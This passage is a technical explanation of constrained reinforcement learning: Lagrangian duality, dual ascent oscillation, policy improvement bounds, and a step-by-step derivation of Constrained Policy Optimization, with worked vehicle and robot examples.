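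A different approach reduces the constrained problem to a series of ordinary MDPs. It puts a price $\lambda\ge0$, the *Lagrange multiplier*, on each unit of cost above the limit. The resulting function is the *Lagrangian*:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big)$$

If there are several limits, each has its own multiplier. For a fixed $\lambda$, maximising the Lagrangian is equivalent to solving the fixed-penalty problem with reward $r-\lambda C$, because the remaining term, $\lambda d$, does not depend on the policy.

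Let $g(\lambda)$ be the largest value of the Lagrangian over all policies, for a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$. A feasible policy's cost is at or below the limit, so its Lagrangian is at least as large as its return. Therefore $g(\lambda)$ is an upper bound on the best feasible return. The *dual problem* is to find the multiplier that minimises this bound. The *duality gap* is the difference between the lowest bound and the best feasible return.

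For the vehicle, $g(\lambda)$ is the larger of $20-6\lambda$ (always fast) and $10+4\lambda$ (always slow):

| Multiplier | Policies that maximise the Lagrangian | Return | Cost return | Upper bound $g(\lambda)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Always fast | 20 | 10 | 17 |
| 1 | All policies tie | 10 to 20 | 0 to 10 | 14 |
| 2 | Always slow | 10 | 0 | 18 |

The lowest bound is 14, at a multiplier of 1. This equals the best feasible return, so the gap is zero. The multiplier also gives the increase in the best return per unit increase in the limit, so raising the limit from 4 to 5 would raise the best return from 14 to 15.

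### Why the duality gap is zero

In a finite CMDP, the zero duality gap follows from standard linear programming theory. Altman showed that the linear program and its dual also have no gap in problems with countably many states, under appropriate conditions. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves the result for continuous states and actions, the usual setting in robotics. The proof assumes that rewards and costs are bounded and that at least one policy keeps every cost strictly below its limit (Slater's condition).

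The result isn't obvious, because return is not a concave function of the policy, and non-concave problems often have a duality gap. The chance of reaching a state after three steps is a product of action probabilities from earlier steps, so averaging two policies' action probabilities does not average their returns. However, the average of their occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of some policy, and that policy's return and cost returns are the averages of the original two.

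Averaging the occupancy measures of the best policies for limits of 2 and 6 gives a policy that meets a limit of 4 and earns the average of their returns. The best return for a limit of 4 is therefore at least that average. The same argument applies to any two limits and any weighted average, so the best return is a concave function of the limit, and the duality gap is zero by a classical theorem.

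This argument holds only if reward and cost share the same set of occupancy measures, and hence the same transition model. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a duality gap appears once the transition model is uncertain.

A neural network cannot represent every possible policy, so restricting the search to neural networks can also open a small gap. Paternain and colleagues bound this gap by a constant times $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\epsilon$ measures how closely the network can match any policy's action probabilities. With $\gamma=0.99$, the division multiplies $\epsilon$ by 100. They acknowledge that many networks used in practice output only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance, and so cannot approximate every policy. For instance, a network that outputs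 a bell curve over speeds cannot mix fast and slow speeds without often choosing speeds in between.

One test of the theory used a grid with two bridges, where the agent had to avoid the unsafe one with 99% probability. The duality gap vanished when the best policy was found exactly for each multiplier, and shrank more slowly with only one policy-gradient step per multiplier. Coarser policies, which had to treat groups of neighbouring squares alike, had larger gaps.

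### Dual ascent and its oscillation

*Dual ascent* finds the multiplier by trial and error. The algorithm computes the best policy for the current multiplier, measures its cost return, and updates:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The price rises when the policy is over the limit and falls when it is under. Each update is a gradient step that lowers the bound $g(\lambda)$, so some researchers, including Paternain and colleagues, call the method dual descent. CPO instead computes its multipliers afresh at each policy update.

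Suppose the vehicle's multiplier starts at 0 and the step size is 0.03. The best policy is always fast, which is 6 over the limit, so each update adds 0.18. After five updates the multiplier is 0.90, and it then repeats a cycle:

| Multiplier | Policy | Cost return | Next multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | Always fast | 10 | 1.08 |
| 1.08 | Always slow | 0 | 0.96 |
| 0.96 | Always fast | 10 | 1.14 |
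| 1.14 | Always slow | 0 | 1.02 |
| 1.02 | Always slow | 0 | 0.90 |

Over the cycle, the average cost return is 4 and the average return is 14, as they should be. But the algorithm never produces the 40% policy. Whenever the designer stops training, the resulting vehicle either incurs two and a half times the permitted cost or forgoes all the extra reward. A smaller step size keeps the multiplier closer to 1 but does not change this.

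Paternain and colleagues proved that dual ascent comes close to the best return, but their bound applies to the value $g(\lambda)$, not to the policy. In a later paper, *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) explain that the best constrained policy always maximises the Lagrangian at the best multiplier, but many other policies may maximise it too. When every optimal policy for the constrained problem randomises, such ties are unavoidable, because maximising the Lagrangian at a fixed multiplier is an ordinary MDP, which always has a deterministic optimal policy. Knowing the best multiplier is then not enough to determine which policy to use.

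In their example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and, subject to that, as much time as possible at a base between them. When both multipliers are 1, every policy has the same Lagrangian value. With any other multipliers, the policies that maximise the Lagrangian generally fail the time requirements.

Training a neural network to completion for every multiplier takes a lot of computation, so *primal-dual* methods usually take one gradient step on the policy and one on the multiplier. The policy then responds to changes in the multiplier with a delay. In Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' test on the monitoring task, one multiplier passed 1 after about 382,000 rollouts, but the policy took roughly 8,000 more rollouts to switch. The multiplier kept growing during that delay, which made the temporary violations larger.

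### Recovering a usable policy

The simplest remedy is to average over the policies from training by saving them all and picking one at random at the start of each run. The vehicle is then fast throughout two runs in five and slow throughout the rest, which gives the right averages. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues consider it impractical to store the whole sequence of weights for large networks. Averaging the weights is no substitute, because the resulting network does not in general behave like an average of the policies.

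*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* proposes updating the multiplier faster than the policy, whereas most two-timescale methods for CMDPs update it more slowly. In Szepesvári's simulation of a one-state, two-action problem much like the vehicle's, the policy swung between its two extremes indefinitely when the multiplier was slower, and settled on the correct mixture when the multiplier was faster. Szepesvári still found the oscillations and slow convergence worrying in such a simple problem, and knew of no complete analysis of the method.

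*Reinforcement Learning for Constrained and Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Gattami, Bai and Aggarwal, 2019) avoids the tie by treating the problem as a game. The reward becomes another requirement, such as a return of at least 14. An opponent picks whichever requirement the policy meets by the smallest margin, and the agent chooses the policy that makes this margin as large as possible. If the vehicle drives fast with probability $p$, its margins are $10p-4$ for return and $4-10p$ for cost. Both are nonnegative only at $p=0.4$, so the game singles out the right policy. The designer can find the 14 by raising the required return when the agent can meet it and lowering it when the agent can't. Gattami and colleagues prove that their learning algorithm converges for finite problems in which every state remains reachable from every other under any policy.

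Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' own solution, *state augmentation*, makes the switching part of the policy. During training, the agent learns how to act for every value of the multiplier, which it observes as part of the state. After training, the multiplier keeps changing in response to the costs the agent incurs. It records how far the agent has gone over or under its limits, and the agent adjusts its behaviour accordingly. They tested this on a task where the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, respectively. All 100 test runs, each 200,000 steps long, met all four requirements.

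Their guarantee covers long-run averages and does not carry over directly to discounted costs. Suppose the vehicle starts with a multiplier of 0 and updates it after every step, with a limit of 0.4 per step and the same step size of 0.03. It drives fast for the first 56 steps. In the long run it will drive fast 40% of the time, but those early steps alone have a discounted cost of 9.97, against a limit of 4. Starting the multiplier near 1 avoids most of the excess, but the designer would have to know that value in advance.

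## How much one policy update can change reward and cost

CPO is designed to keep every intermediate policy close to feasible, unlike primal-dual methods, whose multiplier lags behind the costs. Ideally, each update would pick the policy with the highest return among the feasible policies near the current one, $\pi_k$. That requires the returns and cost returns of policies that have never been run, but the algorithm has only a batch of trajectories from $\pi_k$. Achiam and colleagues therefore estimate both quantities from this batch and prove a bound on the error.

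### The performance difference identity

The starting point is an exact formula, which Kakade and Langford used in 2002, for the difference in return between any two policies:

$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A^{\pi}(s,a)\big]$$

Here $\rho_{\pi'}(s)$ is the discounted frequency with which the new policy $\pi'$ visits state $s$, which equals its occupancy measure summed over actions. The gain from switching policies is the sum of the old policy's advantages along the new policy's trajectories.

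The proof relies on value terms cancelling. The advantage $A^\pi(s,a)$ is the average of $r+\gamma V^\pi(s')-V^\pi(s)$ over next states $s'$. In the discounted sum of these terms along a trajectory, each $\gamma V^\pi(s')$ cancels the $-V^\pi(s)$ of the following step, leaving the discounted sum of rewards minus the old policy's value at the starting state. The same formula holds for cost, with cost advantages in place of reward advantages.

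If the new policy's expected cost advantage is zero or negative in every state, its cost return cannot rise, whichever states it visits. This condition rarely holds in practice. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) explain in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* that, for reward, estimation errors will typically leave some states where the expected advantage has the wrong sign. The outcome then depends on how often the new policy visits those states, and the old policy's data don't contain that information.

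### The surrogate

The usual way round this is to pretend that the new policy visits the same states as the old one:

$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)\approx\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_{\pi},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A^{\pi}(s,a)\big]$$

This estimate, called the *surrogate*, still averages over the new policy's actions. Both policies' action probabilities are known, so the algorithm can use actions sampled from the old policy and weight each by $\pi'(a|s)/\pi(a|s)$.

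The surrogate has the same value and gradient as the true return at the current policy, so it is accurate to first order for small changes in the policy's parameters. A sufficiently small step that improves the surrogate therefore also improves the return, but the gradient doesn't determine how small the step must be.

Suppose the delivery robot makes only two choices on each run. At the junction, it enters the lobby with probability $p$. Once in the lobby, it drives fast with probability $q$, at a cost of 1, and then parks for good. With $\gamma=0.99$, the cost return is $0.99\,pq$. The current policy has $p=q=0.1$ and a cost return of 0.0099. If an update raises both probabilities to 0.5, the surrogate combines the change in $p$ with the old $q$ and the change in $q$ with the old $p$, and predicts a cost return of 0.089. The true cost return is 0.248, because the robot now enters the lobby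 more often and is also more likely to drive fast once there. If both probabilities rise only to 0.11, the prediction is within 1% of the true value.

### Bounding the error

Achiam and colleagues bound the surrogate's error using the *total variation divergence* between the two policies in each state:

$$D_{TV}(\pi'\|\pi)[s]=\tfrac12\sum_a\big|\pi'(a|s)-\pi(a|s)\big|$$

For two actions, this is the change in the probability of either one, so moving from 50% to 57% gives a divergence of 0.07. The first bound (Corollary 1 in their paper) limits how far the return can fall short of the surrogate:

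$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_\pi,\,a\sim\pi'}\Big[A^\pi(s,a)-\frac{2\gamma\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma}D_{TV}(\pi'\|\pi)[s]\Big]$$

Corollary 2 limits how far the cost can exceed it:

$$J_C(\pi')-J_C(\pi)\ \le\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_\pi,\,a\sim\pi'}\Big[A_C^\pi(s,a)+\frac{2\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{1-\gamma}D_{TV}(\pi'\|\pi)[s]\Big]$$

The number $\epsilon_C$ is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's expected cost advantage, $\max_s|\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'}[A_C^\pi(s,a)]|$. The number $\epsilon$ is defined the same way for reward.

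The effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, enters the error twice. The first factor arises because return sums advantages over the whole horizon. The second arises because a single different action can change which states the robot visits for the rest of the run, so the difference in state frequencies can be up to $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the average divergence between the policies. This limit assumes that the transition model is the same for both policies.

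Earlier bounds had much the same form. Kakade and Langford's applied only when the new policy was a mixture of the old one and another. Schulman and colleagues extended the bound to arbitrary policies, but their error term used the largest divergence between the two policies in any state, which an algorithm can't measure when it has seen only some of the states. Achiam (2016), in *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration*, replaced the largest divergence with the average over states that the old policy visits, which can be estimated from samples. But $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon_C$ are still maxima over all states. Achiam suggested using either a worst-case value for them, which may make the steps too cautious, or a reasonable guess, which may let performance fall.

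Achiam and colleagues call their bounds tight, meaning that the bounds are exact when the two policies are identical. The bounds can be very loose when the policies differ. In the lobby example, $\epsilon_C$ is 0.4 for the larger update, and the error bound from Corollary 2 is about 35, even though the robot's cost can never exceed 1. The actual error is 0.16, so the bound is about 220 times the actual error. The ratio is about the same for the smaller update.

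### From divergence to a trust region

Trust-region algorithms measure the change in policy by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is smooth and therefore easier to optimise with:

$$D_{KL}(\pi'\|\pi)[s]=\sum_a\pi'(a|s)\log\frac{\pi'(a|s)}{\pi(a|s)}$$

The KL divergence is zero if the policies agree, and infinite if the new policy takes an action that the old one never takes. *Pinsker's inequality* uses it to bound the total variation distance: $D_{TV}\le\sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$. Because the square root is concave, the inequality also holds for averages over states, so if the average KL divergence is at most $\delta$, the average total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$.

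The policies within this distance of $\pi_k$ form the trust region. With the common setting $\delta=0.01$, the average total variation is at most 0.071, so an update that changed every state equally could move a fifty-fifty choice to about 57%. *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) points out that replacing the average KL divergence with any divergence at least as large keeps the same guarantees, so later methods can reshape the region.

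### An update that never breaks a limit

The most cautious way to use the bounds is to subtract the worst-case error from the surrogate return and add it to the surrogate cost. Writing $\bar D_{KL}$ for the average KL divergence from $\pi_k$, the update is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]-\alpha\sqrt{\bar D_{KL}}$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]+\beta\sqrt{\bar D_{KL}}\le d$$

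with $\alpha=\sqrt2\,\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ and $\beta=\sqrt2\,\gamma\epsilon_C/(1-\gamma)^2$. Keeping the current policy scores exactly zero and meets the limit if $\pi_k$ does, so the best candidate scores at least zero. By the two corollaries, its true return is then no lower than before and its true cost return is within the limit. If the first policy is feasible and the advantages are exact, this holds for the whole of training.

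In practice, the update barely changes the policy. The coefficients depend on the new policy, which is unknown before the update, so a workable version has to fix them in advance. Achiam's 2016 algorithm sets $\epsilon$ to the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. In its total-variation form, the objective can then gain at most $2\epsilon D_{TV}$ in a state, while the penalty there is $2\gamma\epsilon D_{TV}/(1-\gamma)$, or $198\,\epsilon D_{TV}$ with $\gamma=0.99$. Whenever $\gamma$ exceeds one half, the penalty is larger than any possible gain, so the best update is to leave the policy unchanged.

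The bound from Schulman and colleagues does allow the policy to change, because its penalty is proportional to the KL divergence and not to its square root, but they remark that the steps would be very small. With $\gamma=0.99$, the KL divergence could be at most about 0.000013 in any state, which is enough to shift a fifty-fifty choice between two actions to 50.25% and 49.75%.

### The trust-region update

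Schulman and colleagues' practical algorithm, TRPO, drops the penalty and maximises the surrogate return within the trust region. Limiting the divergence in every state, as in the theory, would require one constraint per state, so they limited the average divergence as a heuristic. The two versions performed similarly in their experiments. TRPO trained policies for simulated swimming, hopping and walking, and for playing Atari games from screen images, with returns that tended to rise from one update to the next.

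CPO adds the surrogate cost to TRPO's problem:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\le d\quad\text{and}\quad\bar D_{KL}\le\delta$$

The term with $\beta$ has gone, so the new policy's estimated cost may go right up to the limit and its true cost may go over. Corollary 2 and Pinsker's inequality bound the excess. This is Proposition 2 of the CPO paper:

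$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\ \le\ d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Proposition 1 gives the matching result for reward, which also applies to TRPO: one update can lower the return by at most $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$.

The cost bound is relative to the limit, so excesses do not build up over training. Even if $\pi_k$ is over the limit, the next policy obeys the same bound, as long as some policy in the trust region satisfies the surrogate constraint. The return bound is relative to the previous policy's return, so losses can build up in theory, since every update could lower the return by the full amount.

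If the cost limit is 0.1, the larger update in the lobby example would pass CPO's test. Its surrogate cost is 0.089, and its average KL divergence is about 0.006, because the robot spends most of the discounted time parked, with no decisions to make. If the reward favours fast trips through the lobby, CPO can therefore accept a policy whose true cost is about two and a half times the limit. This doesn't contradict Proposition 2, whose upper bound on the cost is about 560 in this case.

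### The size of the allowance

With $\delta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the allowance in Proposition 2 is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon_C$. A cost of 0 or 1 per step can add up to at most 100. If the limit itself is small, the proposition therefore rules something out only when $\epsilon_C$ is below about 0.07. Achiam and colleagues used $\gamma=0.995$ in their own experiments, which makes the condition stricter:

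| Discount factor | Allowance with $\delta=0.01$ | Largest possible cost return | $\epsilon_C$ must be below about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $13\,\epsilon_C$ | 10 | 0.79 |
| 0.99 | $1{,}400\,\epsilon_C$ | 100 | 0.07 |
| 0.995 | $5{,}600\,\epsilon_C$ | 200 | 0.04 |
| 0.999 | $141{,}000\,\epsilon_C$ | 1,000 | 0.007 |

A small change in the policy can produce an $\epsilon_C$ of 0.07. Suppose that in one state the robot chooses evenly between two actions, one of which leads to one more expected collision than the other. If the update raises the probability of the worse action from 50% to 57%, the expected cost advantage in that state is 0.07, and the allowance is about as large as the highest possible cost.

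A useful guarantee requires a very small $\epsilon_C$. Suppose the cost limit is 2.5, the discounted equivalent of 25 unsafe steps in 1,000. Guaranteeing that the cost never exceeds twice this limit would require $\epsilon_C$ to be below 0.002.

The trust region doesn't keep $\epsilon_C$ small either, because it limits an average and $\epsilon_C$ is a maximum. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* that bounding the average KL divergence does not bound the maximum. If the policy changes in only one state, the average can be as close to zero as you like, provided the old policy visits that state rarely enough. With $\delta=0.01$, a state that accounts for 1% of the robot's experience can have a divergence of 1, enough to raise the probability of driving fast from 10% to 69%. Rare states matter for safety because the robot may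 have little data on them, and the new policy may visit them more often.

The designer could choose a smaller $\delta$. If the policy change is spread evenly over states, $\epsilon_C$ shrinks with the step, so the allowance falls roughly in proportion to $\delta$. In the fifty-fifty example, $\delta=0.0001$ reduces the allowance from about 99 to about 1, but each update then changes the choice probabilities by less than one percentage point, and training needs many more batches of experience.

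Another option is to discount costs more heavily than rewards. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) gives cost its own discount factor, and only that discount factor appears in its version of the bound. A cost discount factor of 0.9 would make the allowance much smaller, but it would give little weight to harm more than a few dozen steps ahead.

### Long horizons

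Policy improvement bounds weaken as the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1, yet TRPO and related algorithms perform best with $\gamma$ close to 1 (Dai and Gluzman, 2021, *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs*). In this limit, the difference in return per step between two policies converges to the difference in their long-run average rewards, but the lower bound on it goes to minus infinity. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) also finds that the discounted guarantee becomes trivial in this limit, and derives a separate one for average reward. *ACPO* (2023) derives an average-reward guarantee for problems with cost limits.

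Dai and Gluzman's own bound replaces one of the two horizon factors with an *ergodicity coefficient*, which measures how long the effects of a different action last. If the robot takes a wrong turn but is back on its usual route a minute later, the coefficient stays moderate however close $\gamma$ is to 1. They prove that no smaller coefficient of this type would work for every old policy. But the coefficient depends on the transition probabilities under the new policy, so an algorithm can't calculate it from the old policy's data alone. It also helps least when the damage is lasting, such as when the robot breaks down for good and never returns to its route.

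The same difficulty has reappeared in the training of language models, where each token (a word or part of one) counts as an action. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) still starts from Schulman and colleagues' bound. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this training uses no discounting, which makes $1/(1-\gamma)$ infinite, and derives a version of the bound that uses the response length instead. Li and colleagues calculate that for a 4,096-token response with a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 at each token, the classical bound allows an error of 1,677 when the largest possible reward is 1. Their best new bound lowers this to between 4 and 8 for the cases they tabulate, which is still more than the whole range of the reward.

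### Near-constraint satisfaction

The CPO paper's abstract claims guarantees of "near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration". Elsewhere, the paper makes the stronger claim that the method guarantees constraint satisfaction throughout training. Achiam's (2021) doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeats both claims. The stronger one is true of the penalised update, which CPO does not use. For CPO, Proposition 2 supports the weaker claim in that the amount by which the cost can exceed its limit shrinks to zero as the steps get smaller, if $\epsilon_C$ stays bounded. At the settings people use in practice, the proposition generally gives no useful figure for this excess.

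Even this weaker guarantee requires the advantages and the current policy's cost return to be known exactly. Tangri and Calliess note that the CPO bounds leave out the error from estimating these quantities from trajectories. Achiam's 2016 paper shows how to account for errors in the advantages by adding the largest error in each state to the penalty on divergence, but calculating those errors would require the true advantages.

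The surrogate is more reliable than the bound because it is accurate for small steps, while the bound must hold even in environments much harsher than most. In experiments on simulated robot tasks, Achiam and colleagues found that CPO kept costs close to the limit, but a designer with a different robot would have to measure again how far costs exceed it.

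## The CPO update step by step

CPO's trust-region problem involves a neural network with thousands of parameters, and no formula gives its exact solution. Achiam and colleagues therefore solve a simplified version of the problem and check the answer against the original. Each update has four stages:

1. Run the current policy to collect a batch of trajectories.
2. Estimate how reward, cost and action probabilities respond to small changes in the parameters.
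3. Compute the best small step that keeps the estimated cost within the limit. If no such step exists, compute a recovery step that only reduces cost.
4. Shorten the step until it passes a check on the same batch, then change the parameters.

### Four estimates from one batch

Let $x=\theta-\theta_k$ be the change in the parameters. The *reward gradient* $g$ is the policy gradient, the rate at which the surrogate return rises with each parameter, so $g^Tx$ is the predicted gain from the step. The *cost gradient* $b$ is computed the same way from cost advantages, and $b^Tx$ is the predicted change in cost return. The *constraint gap* $c=J_C(\pi_k)-d$ is negative when the policy is under the cost limit $d$ and positive when it is over.

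The fourth estimate is the *Fisher information matrix* $H$, which describes how strongly the parameters affect the action probabilities. The KL divergence from the current policy and its gradient are both zero at $x=0$, so for small steps the divergence is approximately quadratic:

$$\bar D_{KL}\approx\tfrac12\,x^THx$$

If a single parameter $\theta$ sets the probability of an action as $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, then $H=p(1-p)$. With $\delta=0.01$, the largest allowed change in $\theta$ is 0.28 when $p=0.5$ and 1.42 when $p=0.01$. The same change in $\theta$ affects the probabilities much less in the second case, so the trust region allows a larger change.

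All four estimates contain sampling error, and the error in $c$ can be large. In Ant-Gather, one of the 2017 tasks, a batch of 100,000 steps contained about 200 full-length runs, and the limit was 0.2 collected bombs per run. If we ignore discounting and assume bombs were collected independently at that rate, the standard error of the average would be about 0.032, or 16% of the limit. The algorithm could not reliably distinguish a policy at the limit from one 10% over it.

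Achiam and colleagues estimated advantages with a standard estimator that has a setting between 0 and 1. The estimator relies on the costs that followed an action when the setting is near 1, and on a value network's predictions when it is near 0. For the ant and humanoid robots, a setting of 1 for cost made $b$ much too large, and CPO took unsafe steps. For example, if the policy is over the limit and $b$ is twice its true size, a step that should remove the whole excess removes only half of it. They used 0.5 for these robots, and 0.92 worked nearly as well.

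### The linearised problem and its dual

With straight-line approximations for reward and cost and the quadratic one for divergence, the update becomes

$$\max_x\ g^Tx\quad\text{subject to}\quad c+b^Tx\le0\quad\text{and}\quad\tfrac12\,x^THx\le\delta$$

The trust region is an ellipsoid around the current parameters, and the cost constraint is a flat boundary that may cut through it. The best step goes to the point furthest in the direction of $g$ that lies inside the ellipsoid and on the permitted side of the boundary.

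Lagrange multipliers give the solution. Let $\nu\ge0$ be the price of cost and $\lambda\ge0$ the price of divergence:

$$L(x,\lambda,\nu)=g^Tx-\nu\,(c+b^Tx)-\lambda\,\big(\tfrac12x^THx-\delta\big)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $x$ to zero gives the form of the step:

$$x=\frac1\lambda\,H^{-1}(g-\nu b)$$

The direction $g-\nu b$ is the gradient of reward minus priced cost, as in a Lagrangian method. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ lengthens the step in directions that barely affect the policy, and $1/\lambda$ sets the overall length. Substituting this step back into the Lagrangian leaves the dual problem, with only the two prices as unknowns:

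$$\min_{\lambda,\nu\ge0}\ \frac{1}{2\lambda}\big(q-2r\nu+s\nu^2\big)-\nu c+\lambda\delta$$

Here $q=g^TH^{-1}g$, $r=g^TH^{-1}b$ and $s=b^TH^{-1}b$ are ordinary numbers. A problem with thousands of unknowns has therefore become one with two.

The dual extends to $m$ constraints: $b$ becomes a matrix with one column per constraint, $\nu$ becomes a vector of $m$ multipliers, and the dual has $m+1$ unknowns. It remains convex, so an algorithm can solve it numerically at each update. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (2021), which extends CPO to several agents learning together, presents the step in this form.

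For a single limit, Achiam and colleagues derive a closed form. If the limit affects the step, then

$$\lambda=\sqrt{\frac{q-r^2/s}{2\delta-c^2/s}},\qquad \nu=\frac{r+\lambda c}{s}$$

The term $c^2/s$ is the part of the step budget $2\delta$ needed to reach the cost boundary by the shortest route. The step uses the rest of the budget to move along the boundary, following the component of the reward gradient that does not affect cost. If the formula gives a negative $\nu$, the cost limit does not affect the step, so CPO sets $\nu=0$ and $\lambda=\sqrt{q/2\delta}$, which gives TRPO's step.

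The paper's theorem gives the closed form for a trust region of $x^THx\le\delta$, whereas the algorithm's constraint is $\frac{1}{2}x^THx\le\delta$. Using the formula in the algorithm therefore requires replacing $\delta$ with $2\delta$, as above. Otherwise, the trust region will have only 71% of its intended radius.

### A worked example

Suppose the policy has two parameters, $H$ is the identity matrix, $g=(3,4)$, $b=(1,0)$ and $\delta=0.02$. The trust region is then a circle of radius 0.2, and only the first parameter affects cost. Without a cost limit, the best step is $(0.12, 0.16)$, in the direction of $g$. Its predicted gain is 1.00, and it raises cost by 0.12.

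If the cost can rise by only 0.1 before reaching its limit, then $c=-0.1$ and the first parameter can rise by at most 0.1. In the closed-form solution, $q=25$, $r=3$ and $s=1$, so $\lambda=\sqrt{16/0.03}\approx23.1$ and $\nu=3-2.31\approx0.69$. The step is $(0.1, 0.173)$. The predicted gain falls only from 1.00 to 0.99, because a larger change in the second parameter makes up for most of the loss.

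| Constraint gap $c$ | Step | Change in cost | Predicted gain | Price of cost $\nu$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | (0.12, 0.16) | +0.12 | 1.00 | 0 |
| −0.1 | (0.1, 0.173) | +0.10 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| 0 | (0, 0.2) | 0 | 0.80 | 3 |
| 0.1 | (−0.1, 0.173) | −0.10 | 0.39 | 5.31 |
| 0.3 | (−0.2, 0) | −0.20 | −0.60 | Recovery step |

The cost multiplier $\nu$ rises from 0 to 5.31 as the policy's cost approaches and then exceeds the limit, though the gradients stay the same. CPO recomputes $\nu$ at every update, so it has no multiplier learning rate to tune. The step also does not depend on the scale of the reward. Doubling every reward doubles $g$, $\lambda$ and $\nu$ and leaves the step unchanged, whereas a fixed penalty coefficient would need changing.

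The closed form works only if $b$ and $c$ are in matching units. The surrogate cost includes a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which converts an average cost advantage per step into a change in cost return. The CPO code in OmniSafe (2023), a safe reinforcement learning library, computes $c$ from the total cost of an episode but $b$ from the average per step, without this factor. With $\gamma=0.99$, the estimated $b$ is about 100 times too small, so the cost boundary appears about 100 times too far away. In the example, the code would take the full step $(0.12, 0.16)$ even when the cost can rise by only 0.1. If the policy were 0.1 over the limit, the code would take the recovery step and lose 0.60 of reward, although another available step would gain 0.39. Benchmark results for a library's version of CPO therefore depend on implementation choices like this as well as on the algorithm.

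### Conjugate gradients

The formulas require $H^{-1}g$ and $H^{-1}b$. The ant's policy network has about 4,500 parameters, so $H$ has about 20 million entries. For a network with a million parameters, $H$ would have a trillion entries, and inverting it would be impractical.

Like TRPO, CPO uses the *conjugate gradient method*, which solves $Hy=g$ for $y$ without forming or inverting $H$. The method repeatedly improves a guess, and each round needs only the product of $H$ with one vector, which software can compute by differentiating the KL divergence twice. An exact solution would take at most as many rounds as there are parameters, but implementations stop after a small fixed number, so the answer is approximate. A second run gives $H^{-1}b$, and $q$, $r$ and $s$ then follow from simple products. OmniSafe can save more time by estimating $H$ from a fraction of the states in the batch.

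*First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) lists this approximation as one of three sources of error in CPO, along with sampling error and the linear and quadratic approximations. The error can affect safety as well as speed. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) notes that, in its related method, a poorly estimated or ill-conditioned $H$ (one far more sensitive to some directions than others) can give a bad direction for reducing cost.

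### The line search

A step that solves the simplified problem may still violate the constraints of the original one. CPO therefore tries the full step first and shortens it until the surrogate cost and the KL divergence, calculated without the linear and quadratic approximations, are within their limits. This *backtracking line search* reuses the batch, so it needs no new trajectories.

Rare actions show why the check is needed. Suppose a robot drives fast 1% of the time, and the reward favours driving fast more often. With $\delta=0.01$, the quadratic approximation allows a parameter change of 1.42, which raises the probability to 4%. The actual KL divergence of that change is 0.026, more than two and a half times the limit. OmniSafe multiplies the step by 0.8 after each failure. The second attempt, with a divergence of 0.014, also fails. The third, with 0.0075, passes, so the robot now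 drives fast 2.4% of the time.

OmniSafe tries up to 20 step sizes, the last only 1.4% of the original. While the policy is within its limit, a step must also not reduce the surrogate return. If no step passes, the policy is not updated for that batch.

The line search can't detect errors in the surrogate, so it would still accept the larger update from the earlier lobby example at full length. That update's true cost would show up only in the next batch, after the robot had driven through the lobby too fast.

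### The recovery step

Because of such errors, CPO sometimes produces a policy that exceeds the cost limit. If the excess is small, the ordinary update corrects it, as in the row with $c=0.1$. The smallest step that reaches the cost boundary uses $c^2/s$ of the budget, so the update is feasible as long as $c^2/s\le2\delta$, which in the example allows an excess of up to 0.2. If the excess is above about 0.16, returning to the limit also reduces reward.

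If the excess is larger, no step within the trust region meets the limit. CPO then drops the reward and moves as far as it can in the direction that reduces cost fastest:

$$x=-\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{s}}\;H^{-1}b$$

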